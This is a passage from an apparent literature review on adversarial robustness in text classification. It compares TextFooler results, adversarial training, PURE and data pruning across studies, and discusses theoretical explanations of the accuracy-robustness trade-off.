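| FreeLB | 19.51% | 19.50% |

The apparent gain from DDi-AT almost disappeared. FreeLB and PGD kept their gains when training did not rescale the gradients, but those gains were only about two points.

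Reusing the rewrites that fooled the ordinary model would not have exposed the problem. DDi-AT still classified 52.47% of texts correctly under that test.

Very low confidence can also mislead an attack. When Raina and colleagues raised the temperature until DeBERTa gave both labels almost exactly 50%, its accuracy under the misspelling attack DeepWordBug rose from 20.11% to 32.18%. Fitting the temperature to a validation set did not correct this. They had to search for the temperature that made the attack most effective, which lowered accuracy to 21.98%.

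Zheng and colleagues report no calibration test, and Raina and colleagues leave flooding and label smoothing out of their comparison, so it is unknown how much of the gain from these two methods would survive such a test. The gain on AG News seems the most doubtful. Changing only the temperature of an ordinary DeBERTa model on that dataset raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 59.17% when the model was underconfident and to 84.79% when it was overconfident. Zheng and colleagues report 79.4% for label smoothing, which is within the range that temperature alone can produce, although they used a different model.

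For SST-2 and QQP, the temperature check might not find much even if the gains are partly false. With two labels whose raw scores differ by d, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

Confidence rises with d at every temperature T, so changing T does not change how rewrites rank by confidence. TextFooler uses only this ranking to order words and choose replacements, so with exact arithmetic it would make the same choices at any temperature.

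The false gains on film reviews must therefore come from rounding extreme confidences. Raina and colleagues compared how TextFooler ranked words for the ordinary model and for an overconfident copy with identical raw scores, and the average rank correlation was only 0.29.

With two labels, flooding and label smoothing have target confidences of 0.82 and 0.6 on robust examples, far from the point where rounding matters. But these methods could still mislead an attack by changing the order of the confidences. Suppose a model gives "a wonderful film" a confidence of 0.6 because label smoothing was applied to phrases like it, but gives "a marvellous film" 0.8 because that phrase resembles less plain examples, which kept the ordinary target in training. TextFooler would reject replacing "wonderful" with "marvellous" because the swap raises the confidence, even if it was the first step towards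 a successful rewrite. Temperature scaling would not fix this because it preserves the order of the confidences.

The experiment with the other halves cannot rule this out. Smoothing the non-robust half would lower the confidence on less plain texts, which should help guide an attack. So an attack misled by the order of the confidences would also do worst against the model with the smoothed robust half. An attack that uses only the predicted label would be a better test, since the confidences could not mislead it.

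The flooding result counts against one doubt about the original account, that accuracy under attack rose late in training only because confidences approached 1. If that were the only reason, flooding should have lowered this accuracy by preventing such confidences, but it raised it.

### Training at a higher temperature

Some robustness gains remain after the temperature check. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa at a temperature of 200, so the raw scores had to differ by a large amount before the probabilities did. In tests with the adjusted temperature, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83%, compared with 18.79% for training at a temperature of 1, while clean accuracy fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. Accuracy under attack varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Combining FreeLB with the higher temperature raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 19.51% to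 25.17% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

Their explanation is that training compensates for the high temperature by pushing the raw scores further apart, so an attack has to close a larger gap. The result also fits Zheng and colleagues' idea that plain examples stop influencing the model too soon. If the raw scores for two labels differ by 20 in favour of the right one, the loss is about two billionths at a temperature of 1 but 0.64 at a temperature of 200. Easy examples would therefore keep influencing the model for much longer at the higher temperature. Raina and colleagues did not separate examples by robustness, so they did not test this second explanation.

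### Adversarial training on embeddings and on words

Studies disagree about how much adversarial training on embeddings helps. Both Zheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2 and attacked it with TextFooler. Their ordinary models were almost equally robust, at 6.1% and 6.32%, so the attacks were probably similar. Yet models trained with FreeLB, one such method, reached 29.4% in the first study and 10.76% in the second. The gap probably comes from how each study ran FreeLB, whose results depend on the size and number of perturbation steps.

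An older comparison shows how these choices can affect the apparent trade-off. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on IMDB and on MR, a set of film-review sentences, and used Yelp reviews to measure out-of-distribution accuracy. They compared embedding perturbations with three methods that replace words during training. A2T replaces the word with the largest loss gradient with a synonym, A2T-MLM takes candidate replacements from a masked language model, and the third method uses BERT-Attack.

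They also tested back-translation, which paraphrases each text before training by translating it into another language and back. These paraphrases are not designed to fool the model. The table gives the results for models trained on IMDB, with attack success averaged over TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO, which searches for combinations of word replacements.

| Training method | Average attack success | TextFooler success | Clean accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Training time |
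|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 80.6% | 93.49% | 91.24% | 79 min |
| Back-translation | 41.6% | 45.9% | 93.44% | 91.50% | 211 min |
| A2T | 59.5% | 86.5% | 92.59% | 89.97% | 1,601 min |
| A2T-MLM | 49.2% | 65.3% | 92.70% | 89.15% | 1,494 min |
| BERT-Attack | 52.6% | 72.8% | 92.63% | 90.04% | 1,495 min |
| PGD on embeddings | 66.2% | 94.7% | 93.80% | 92.11% | 158 min |

Word replacement made the model harder to attack on average but lowered both kinds of accuracy. Embedding perturbations did the reverse. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that word swaps sometimes change a text's meaning but not its label, so the model trains on mislabelled examples. This is plausible given how often human judges rejected the output of such attacks. Poor paraphrases, rather than robustness itself, may therefore account for part of the lost accuracy.

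The back-translation results support that view. Back-translation reduced average attack success by 22 points on IMDB, while clean accuracy stayed the same and out-of-distribution accuracy rose slightly. On MR the reduction was smaller, from 62.0% to 56.5%, about the same as for word replacement. But models trained with word replacement scored between 80.41% and 83.62% on Yelp, compared with 87.06% for ordinary training and 87.77% for back-translation. The paper concludes that replacing words during training gives better robustness than augmentation, but this does not hold for its IMDB results.

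Back-translation adds a second version of each text, so the model also trains on more examples. A control with the same number of updates on unaltered texts would show how much the extra training contributes to the gain. The IMDB gain may not carry over to short texts, since Altinisik and colleagues attribute it to long reviews, which give a translation system more chances to vary the wording.

The embedding perturbations probably did poorly because they were too small. Altinisik and colleagues limited them to a length of 0.003, while Raina and colleagues allowed a length of 1. On MR, PGD raised TextFooler's success rate from 82.1% to 87.8% in the earlier study but lowered it from 93.76% to 86.67% in Wang and colleagues' tests. A perturbation of 0.003 may be too small to resemble a word swap but large enough to discourage overfitting, which would explain why it improved accuracy but not robustness.

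Altinisik and colleagues suggest instead that accuracy rose because PGD training made neurons more specialised. They trained BERT to label parts of speech and looked for neurons that responded to one kind of word. For the neurons linked to present-tense verbs ending in "-s", the share of top-ranked words that were such verbs rose from 40% to 90% with PGD training. The evidence is weak, however, because the equivalent share for past-tense verbs fell from 100% to zero, and the experiment did not use the sentiment task on which accuracy had improved.

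### Removing the main component of each text

Wang and colleagues take an approach that needs neither adversarial examples nor a ranking of the training data. Their method, PURE, changes the way BERT combines its word representations. At the last layer, BERT represents a text as a table X with one row for each token. PURE finds v, the direction of length 1 along which the rows are largest overall, and subtracts that part from each row:

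X_new = X − (X v) vᵀ

Suppose a text has three tokens with the representations (4, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 0). The first numbers are large and all positive, so v is (1, 0). Subtracting each row's component along v leaves (0, 1), (0, −2) and (0, 0). The average of the rows changes from (3, −0.33) to (0, −0.33), so the classifier can no longer rely on what the tokens had most strongly in common. PURE then combines information across the rows with a simple form of attention, averages them and passes the result to the classifier. Fine-tuning proceeds as usual, with these steps in place from the start.

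Wang and colleagues argue that one dominant direction makes a classifier easier to attack, and that spreading the information more evenly makes its decisions more stable. Common words tend to lie along that direction, and most of the information it carries does not help to identify the label. Because some of that information does help, they expect a small loss of clean accuracy.

They attacked the whole test set of each dataset instead of a sample. The table shows results for BERT-base under TextFooler. Subj contains sentences labelled by whether they are subjective, CR contains customer reviews, and MRPC and SICK contain sentence pairs.

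| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, under attack | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, under attack | PURE, clean | PURE, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.09% | 6.32% | 92.15% | 10.76% | 90.88% | 30.37% |
| MR | 85.64% | 5.35% | 86.30% | 7.32% | 85.64% | 25.89% |
| Subj | 97.40% | 25.30% | 97.50% | 44.40% | 96.75% | 67.85% |
| CR | 92.28% | 3.99% | 92.82% | 11.70% | 88.82% | 37.23% |
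| MRPC | 84.40% | 2.32% | 85.45% | 11.48% | 82.20% | 17.22% |
| SICK | 86.93% | 20.81% | 88.79% | 28.05% | 84.32% | 38.67% |

PURE raised accuracy under attack by 15 to 43 points. It did not reduce clean accuracy on MR, but it reduced it by 3.5 points on CR. FreeLB improved both measures on all six datasets compared with ordinary training, but its gains in accuracy under attack were smaller than PURE's. Choosing between the two defences therefore still involves a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

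Wang and colleagues also added adversarial texts to SST-2, up to four for each original. The average share of accuracy that the model lost under three attacks fell, then levelled off at around three or four added texts per original. The loss was 81.73% with ordinary fine-tuning, and adding texts never brought it down to PURE's 58.35%.

Confidence may be a problem here too, because PURE changes the representation that determines it. PURE also finds the main direction with a random approximation. If the approximation differs between queries, the confidence for the same text may fluctuate slightly and hide the small drops that TextFooler searches for. Repeating the attack with an exact calculation and an adjusted temperature would test both possibilities.

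### Newer pre-trained models

These studies give little sign that simply switching to a better pre-trained model improves both accuracy and robustness. On the film-review sentences, Raina and colleagues found that the newer models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, were more accurate than BERT on ordinary text but slightly less accurate under attack. Clean accuracy was 85.08% for BERT, 88.27% for RoBERTa and 88.96% for DeBERTa. Under the TextFooler attack, accuracy was 21.01% for BERT, 17.01% for RoBERTa and 17.82% for DeBERTa.

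Wang and colleagues found much the same on SST-2 with Qwen2.5, a generative model that predicts the next token instead of filling gaps. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 93.47% on clean text and 5.66% under TextFooler, compared with 92.09% and 6.32% for BERT. The results show that higher clean accuracy need not bring more resistance to word swaps. They do not isolate the effect of scale, because the models differ in design and training data as well as size.

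PURE also worked less well on Qwen2.5. Removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler only to 9.06% and lowered clean accuracy to 91.43%. Removing three gave 13.18% under attack and 91.16% on clean text, but removing five reduced clean accuracy to 87.64% with almost no further gain in robustness. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to different representations. A single dimension tends to dominate in BERT and its relatives, while earlier work on the generative model GPT-2 found three dimensions of more equal weight.

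## Explanations of the trade-off

Training on half of SST-2 or QQP raised or lowered robustness, depending on which examples remained. Researchers have offered four explanations for the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The model may rely on patterns that an attack can reverse, it may have too few training examples, or its decision boundary may pass too close to the inputs. Finally, current training methods may fail to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even though one exists.

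The theory behind these explanations mostly concerns numerical inputs, such as pixel values. Maloyan (2026) notes in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that methods built for images are hard to transfer directly to language models because text consists of discrete tokens. Each explanation's prediction for pruned text is therefore an inference.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

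Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe an artificial task in which accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data. It has two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. The first feature is strong:

x₁ = y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise

The other d features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean only slightly on the side of the true label:

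xᵢ ~ N(ηy, 1)

Suppose there are 900 weak features and η is 0.1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 keeps the mean at 0.1y but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√900, or 0.033. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

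An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.2, can move the mean of the weak features from 0.1y to −0.1y, so that their average gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The same attack can reduce the strong feature's magnitude from 1 to 0.8 but can't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can have both advantages. If p is the reliability of the strong feature and δ is the error rate on unaltered examples, then

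accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

In a set of 1,000 examples, 50 have a misleading strong feature. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes ten errors. Even if all ten are among these 50, it labels the other 40 (80%) correctly by following the weak features instead of the strong one. The attack makes the remaining 950 examples look like those 50, with the weak features and the strong feature indicating different labels. The classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, but they are now wrong, so it labels at most 190 examples correctly, or 19%. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

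In a film review, for example, the strong feature might be a plain verdict such as "I loved it", which remains positive if "loved" is changed to "adored" but is sometimes sarcastic. The weak features might be dozens of small wording choices, each slightly more common in positive or in negative reviews, which disappear when an attack substitutes unusual synonyms.

The comparison is loose because the attacker in the artificial task shifts all the weak features, while TextFooler changed about 6% of the words in an IMDB review. If the attacker could shift only 6% of the weak features by 2η, the average of the weak features would still predict the correct label 99.6% of the time. For TextFooler to succeed, real classifiers must give some words far more weight than others.

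The task also suggests that pruning might change how much a classifier relies on the strong feature. The best classifier gives this feature a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.9 when p is 0.95. On the same scale, the combined evidence from the weak features averages 18. If a pruning rule removes 900 of the 1,000 examples but keeps all 50 with a misleading strong feature, that feature matches the label in only half of the remaining examples. Its weight then falls to zero, and the classifier relies entirely on features that the attack can reverse. Removing only the 50 misleading examples makes the classifier rely more on the strong feature, because that feature is then always right in training.

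Two of the text results fit this pattern. Training on the hard half of QQP kept nearly all of BERT's clean accuracy but almost halved its accuracy under attack, and training on the robust half of SST-2 greatly improved accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy by about one point. However, the linear model cannot explain why robust examples differ from easy ones. An attack of fixed size lowers a linear classifier's score on every example by the same amount, so ranking examples by adversarial loss gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary loss. On text, training on the robust half gave about twice the accuracy under attack of training on the easy half. BERT's sensitivity to attack must therefore vary from text to text, which a linear model does not capture.

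### Non-robust features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for robust and non-robust features in photographs. They call a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after the worst allowed perturbation of each input.

In the first experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. (2019) built a replacement for every training image in CIFAR-10. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented it almost exactly as it represented the original, then gave it the original's label. A network trained normally on these replacements had good accuracy on normal test images, both with and without an attack. As a control, they built replacements using an ordinary network.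 Training on those gave good accuracy without an attack but almost no robustness.

The second experiment kept only non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues changed each image slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then used the wrong class as the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". Networks trained on these seemingly mislabelled images still did well on normal test images. The small changes must therefore contain patterns that also help classify unaltered images, so they cannot be only noise that the network has memorised.

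The researchers did not claim that non-robust features are the only source of vulnerability. Their first experiment also rewrote the images, whereas pruning can only keep or discard a whole review, including both its plain verdict and its habits of wording. Pruning can change how often each pattern agrees with the label, but the remaining reviews still contain non-robust features. This could be one reason BERT's accuracy under attack was still only 23.9% after training on the robust half of SST-2.

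Making training examples easier to classify can also harm robustness. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) used a version of the Tsipras task in which the strong feature also follows a normal distribution. Every feature of each training example was shifted by ε towards the correct label, which moved the two classes further apart. Adversarial training against perturbations of size ε then produced the ordinary, non-robust classifier, because the strengthened weak features still predicted the label after the perturbations used in training. With enough weak features, this classifier's accuracy under attack is below 1%, in conditions where a classifier that uses only the strong feature can exceed 99%.

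Well-separated classes do not guarantee robustness, since the separation may come from features that an attack can reverse. This may help explain why Dang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on text datasets with better-separated classes, though they used ordinary training on unaltered texts.

### The amount of training data

Another possible cause is a shortage of examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, constructed a task in which each example is its class average plus random noise:

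x = yθ + noise

A learner can estimate θ by averaging yx over its n training examples. It then uses this estimate, w, as its weights and predicts the sign of w·x.

Suppose x has 10,000 features, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 5. With a single training example, each weight is mostly noise, but the evidence from 10,000 features adds up. The score of a new positive example averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the prediction is almost always right. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 10,200, which is more than the average score.

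With ten training examples, much of the noise in the weights cancels out, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 3,800. The remaining 6,200 is more than six standard deviations above zero. The learner therefore needs one example for high clean accuracy but several for high accuracy under attack.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that a better learning method cannot remove the gap between the number of examples needed for clean accuracy and the number needed for robustness. If the noise grows in proportion to the fourth root of the number of features d, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy at any d, but the number of examples needed for robustness to an attack of fixed size grows roughly as √d.

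The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every feature is either 1 or −1, so a classifier can undo any shift smaller than 1 by rounding, and one training example is enough for both standard and robust accuracy. A similar rounding step reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The 2023 survey *It Is All About Data* describes later explanations of the gap that also focus on normally distributed data.

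Words are discrete too, but rounding does not help against a word swap, because the new word is as valid an input as the old one. A classifier could undo the swap only by treating synonyms as the same word.

The explanation works well for images when researchers use adversarial training on random subsets of the data. Schmidt and colleagues' networks needed more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same clean accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data. It uses networks whose output cannot change faster than their input, which lets the researchers calculate a guaranteed minimum for accuracy under attack. Their conclusion therefore doesn't depend on how well a particular attack finds adversarial examples.

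Sample size alone cannot explain the text results, because the robust half of SST-2 made BERT much more robust than the full dataset did.

Schmidt and colleagues' theorem assumes that all the examples come from one distribution, which is not true of a selected half of the data. In the averaging task, halving the number of examples raises the noise in the weights by a factor of √2. If the remaining examples are about 30% less noisy, they offset this increase, and if they are cleaner still, the smaller set gives a better classifier. This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' results, in which accuracy under attack rose as more robust examples were added to the subset and fell when the least robust ones were added.

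More training data can reduce an adversarially trained model's performance on clean inputs. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) analysed this effect in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*. More data improved clean performance when models were trained against weak attacks, but soon reduced it when the attacks were strong. With attacks of medium strength, performance improved, then declined, then improved again as the training set grew.

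### Distance from the decision boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = error without an attack + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but are close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across. For a particular attack, it equals clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. On QQP, training BERT on the hard half instead of the full dataset raised its boundary error from 69.3% to 77.8%, but raised its ordinary error by only one percentage point. Training on the robust half lowered the boundary error to 46.8% but raised the ordinary error from 9.9% to 24.5%.

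The trade-off may arise because easy examples lie far from the decision boundary and help to hold it in place. Removing them would then let the boundary bend towards the remaining texts. Whether this happens depends on how the classifier learns.

Suppose each review has two numerical features, one for plain praise and one for unusual wording. An easy positive review lies at (4, 0) and a hard one at (0.5, 1), while two negative reviews lie at (-4, 0) and (-0.5, -1). A simple classifier weights each feature by the difference between the class averages, so the weights are 4.5 and 1. The hard positive review then scores 3.25. An attack that lowers its second feature by 2 reduces the score to 1.25, so the classifier still labels it positive.

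Without the easy reviews, the weights are 0.5 and 1. The hard review now scores 1.25, and the same attack lowers its score to −0.75. The classifier now relies on unusual wording, the feature the attack can change.

A support vector machine, by contrast, places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Here only the hard reviews determine its position, so removing the easy reviews does not move it. Fine-tuning probably lies between these cases, since easy examples influence BERT early in training but have little effect once the model classifies them with high confidence.

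None of the text-pruning experiments measured how far the texts lay from the decision boundary or how pruning moved the boundary. Neither input gradient norms nor confidence reliably indicates this distance for text. The explanation is plausible for QQP, but the evidence is indirect.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in standard image datasets. They measured the distance between each training image and the nearest one from another class. On CIFAR-10, even the closest two images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, while the usual attack can change a pixel value by at most 0.031. In three other datasets, images from different classes also differ by more than twice the attack limit, except for a few duplicates and noisy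 images.

If inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class stays correct under any perturbation smaller than r, because the perturbed input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. The Tsipras task does not meet this condition because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the normal distributions of the weak features overlap.

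The proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that training can find it. It also measures distance to all possible images of a class, whereas a training set contains only a sample. Yang and colleagues found that current methods generalise poorly. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a network trained with TRADES was 33 percentage points more accurate under attack on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced this gap to 8 points. Dropout also raised test accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% without an attack and from 54.37% to 62.41% under attack.

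Yang and colleagues also use their result to justify adversarial pruning, an earlier method developed for classifiers such as nearest neighbours, which label an input by its closest training examples. Adversarial pruning removes training examples near other classes until the classes are far enough apart. AFLite removes the most predictable examples instead, so the two methods should have very different effects on robustness.

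Separation between classes is harder to define for text, because changing a single word can reverse a review's meaning. The classes are separate only if the attack makes no substitution that changes the correct label. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) list synonym replacement among the changes that preserve the label. They argue that people show a classifier can be both accurate and robust to perturbations that people cannot notice.

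Garg and Ramakrishnan's test showed that TextFooler's rewrites do not always preserve a text's correct label. If an attack can turn "a warm film" into "a lukewarm film", a classifier that never changes its answer must be wrong about one of them. Some of the measured trade-off therefore comes from the attack, and more data or better training could not remove that part.

### When correct examples make a model worse

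Raghunathan and colleagues show that limited data can also cause a trade-off, even when a perfect classifier exists. In a small version of their example, the correct answer always equals the first of two features. The model has the smallest weights that fit its training examples, so both weights are zero until an example involves these features.

If we add a correct example in which both features are 1, so the answer is 1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1 but the second away from its true value of 0. If the first feature has a variance of 1 in the test data and the second a variance of 4, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25.

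Deleting this correct example would therefore improve the model, but adding one in which only the second feature is 1 and the answer is 0 would improve it more, because the model could then learn both weights exactly. This case shows how pruning could help even when every removed label is correct, and why the benefit might disappear with enough data.

The extra examples do not need human labels. Raghunathan and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 other images, and ran adversarial training on both sets. The table gives their results under a PGD attack.

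| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images improved both measures for both kinds of adversarial training, but the trade-off remained. On clean images, the ordinary network that used the same unlabelled images was still 4.6 points more accurate than the PGD network and 6.7 points more accurate than the TRADES network.

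Unlabelled data can help more in simpler settings. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a curve-fitting problem in which using unlabelled data removed most of the trade-off. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice for robustness on Schmidt and colleagues' first task.

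Text researchers could apply this to pruning by discarding the labels of suspect examples, keeping the texts, and relabelling them with a model trained on the other examples. None of the text-pruning experiments tried this. The regularised training that Zheng and colleagues tested kept clean accuracy almost unchanged, which is also consistent with the view that the conflict is avoidable. However, part of its gain under attack may come from misleading TextFooler's search.

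Studies differ on how dataset size changes the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. The two groups used different perturbations, and Min and colleagues' analysis suggests that attack strength could determine which pattern appears.

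### Correlations with opposite signs

Some comparisons have found that more accurate models are easier to attack, as would be expected if accuracy and robustness always conflicted. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) cites a test of 18 image networks in which the more accurate ones were more vulnerable.

The evidence from text is weaker. In *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022) studied augmentation that changes a text's label in a known way, such as turning "I love pizza" into "I hate pizza" and reversing the label, or joining two texts and mixing their labels. They trained BERT on ten original texts per class plus augmented versions, then attacked it with TextFooler, DeepWordBug and TextBugger. For the sentiment models, the correlation between accuracy and robustness was −0.28.

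A correlation of this size accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The researchers compared 11 training methods on three sentiment datasets. If each of the 33 models is one data point, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in nine. Results also differed between datasets. Label-changing augmentation raised accuracy on IMDB and Yelp, but lowered TextFooler's attack success rate on IMDB from 86% to 56% and raised it on Yelp from 48% to 61%. On the topic datasets, augmentation generally improved both accuracy and robustness.

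Part of the negative correlation may come from measuring robustness by attack success rate, as Harel-Canada and colleagues do. When a model trained on ten examples per class becomes more accurate, many of its newly correct answers are probably correct by only a small margin and easy for an attack to overturn, which raises the success rate.

Gokhale and colleagues found a positive correlation on digits between robustness and out-of-distribution accuracy across training sets of different sizes. Changing the training method while keeping the amount of data constant can improve one and worsen the other, so their result does not contradict a negative correlation across training methods.

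### Two meanings of "easy"

A training example can be easy to classify because a shortcut identifies its label, or because its wording is plain. In SNLI, the word "not" is a shortcut for the contradiction label. "Bad writing, bad direction and bad acting" is easy because it states the reviewer's opinion clearly. Difficulty scores do not distinguish between these reasons, and many texts are easy for both. The explanations' predictions depend on which kind of easy example a pruning rule removes.

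| Explanation | After removing texts that a shortcut solves | After removing plainly worded texts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | More robust if word swaps break the shortcut, less robust if they do not | Less robust |
| Sample size | Less robust, as after random removal | Less robust than after random removal, because the remaining texts are noisier |
| Distance from the boundary | Either direction, depending on how the boundary moves | Less robust |
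| No inherent conflict | Any loss should shrink with more data | Any loss should shrink with more data |

One dataset can contain both shortcuts that word swaps break and shortcuts that they don't. "Not" has no near-synonym, so a model that relies on it may be hard to fool with word swaps, and removing the examples that teach this shortcut could make the model easier to attack. By contrast, replacing a shared word with a synonym breaks the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests, so removing that shortcut could make the model harder to attack. AFLite removes examples of both shortcuts along with plain examples of the task, so it is unclear from the lower query counts after filtering which of these losses mattered.

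Three of the explanations predict that removing plainly worded texts reduces robustness, so finding such a loss would not show which of them is right. The results also do not clearly show a loss. If the texts that resist perturbation are mostly the plainly worded ones, removing them should reduce robustness the most. But on QQP, BERT scored 18.3% under attack after training on the non-robust half, which leaves out the most robust pairs, and only 11.2% after training on the hard half, which leaves out the easiest pairs. Something besides plain wording must account for the difference.

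Wrong labels are a plausible cause of the trade-off, since many of the hardest QQP pairs seem to be mislabelled and removing easy pairs raises the share of mislabelled pairs in the training set. The four explanations all assume that the training labels are correct.

An experiment could separate the two meanings of "easy" by scoring each text on whether a shortcut solves it and whether it is plainly worded. For sentence pairs, a model given only the hypothesis can find many of the examples that a shortcut solves. Human readers can judge which texts are plainly worded and correct wrong labels at the same time. Researchers could then remove equal numbers of texts that are easy in only one of these ways and compare both results with those of random removal.
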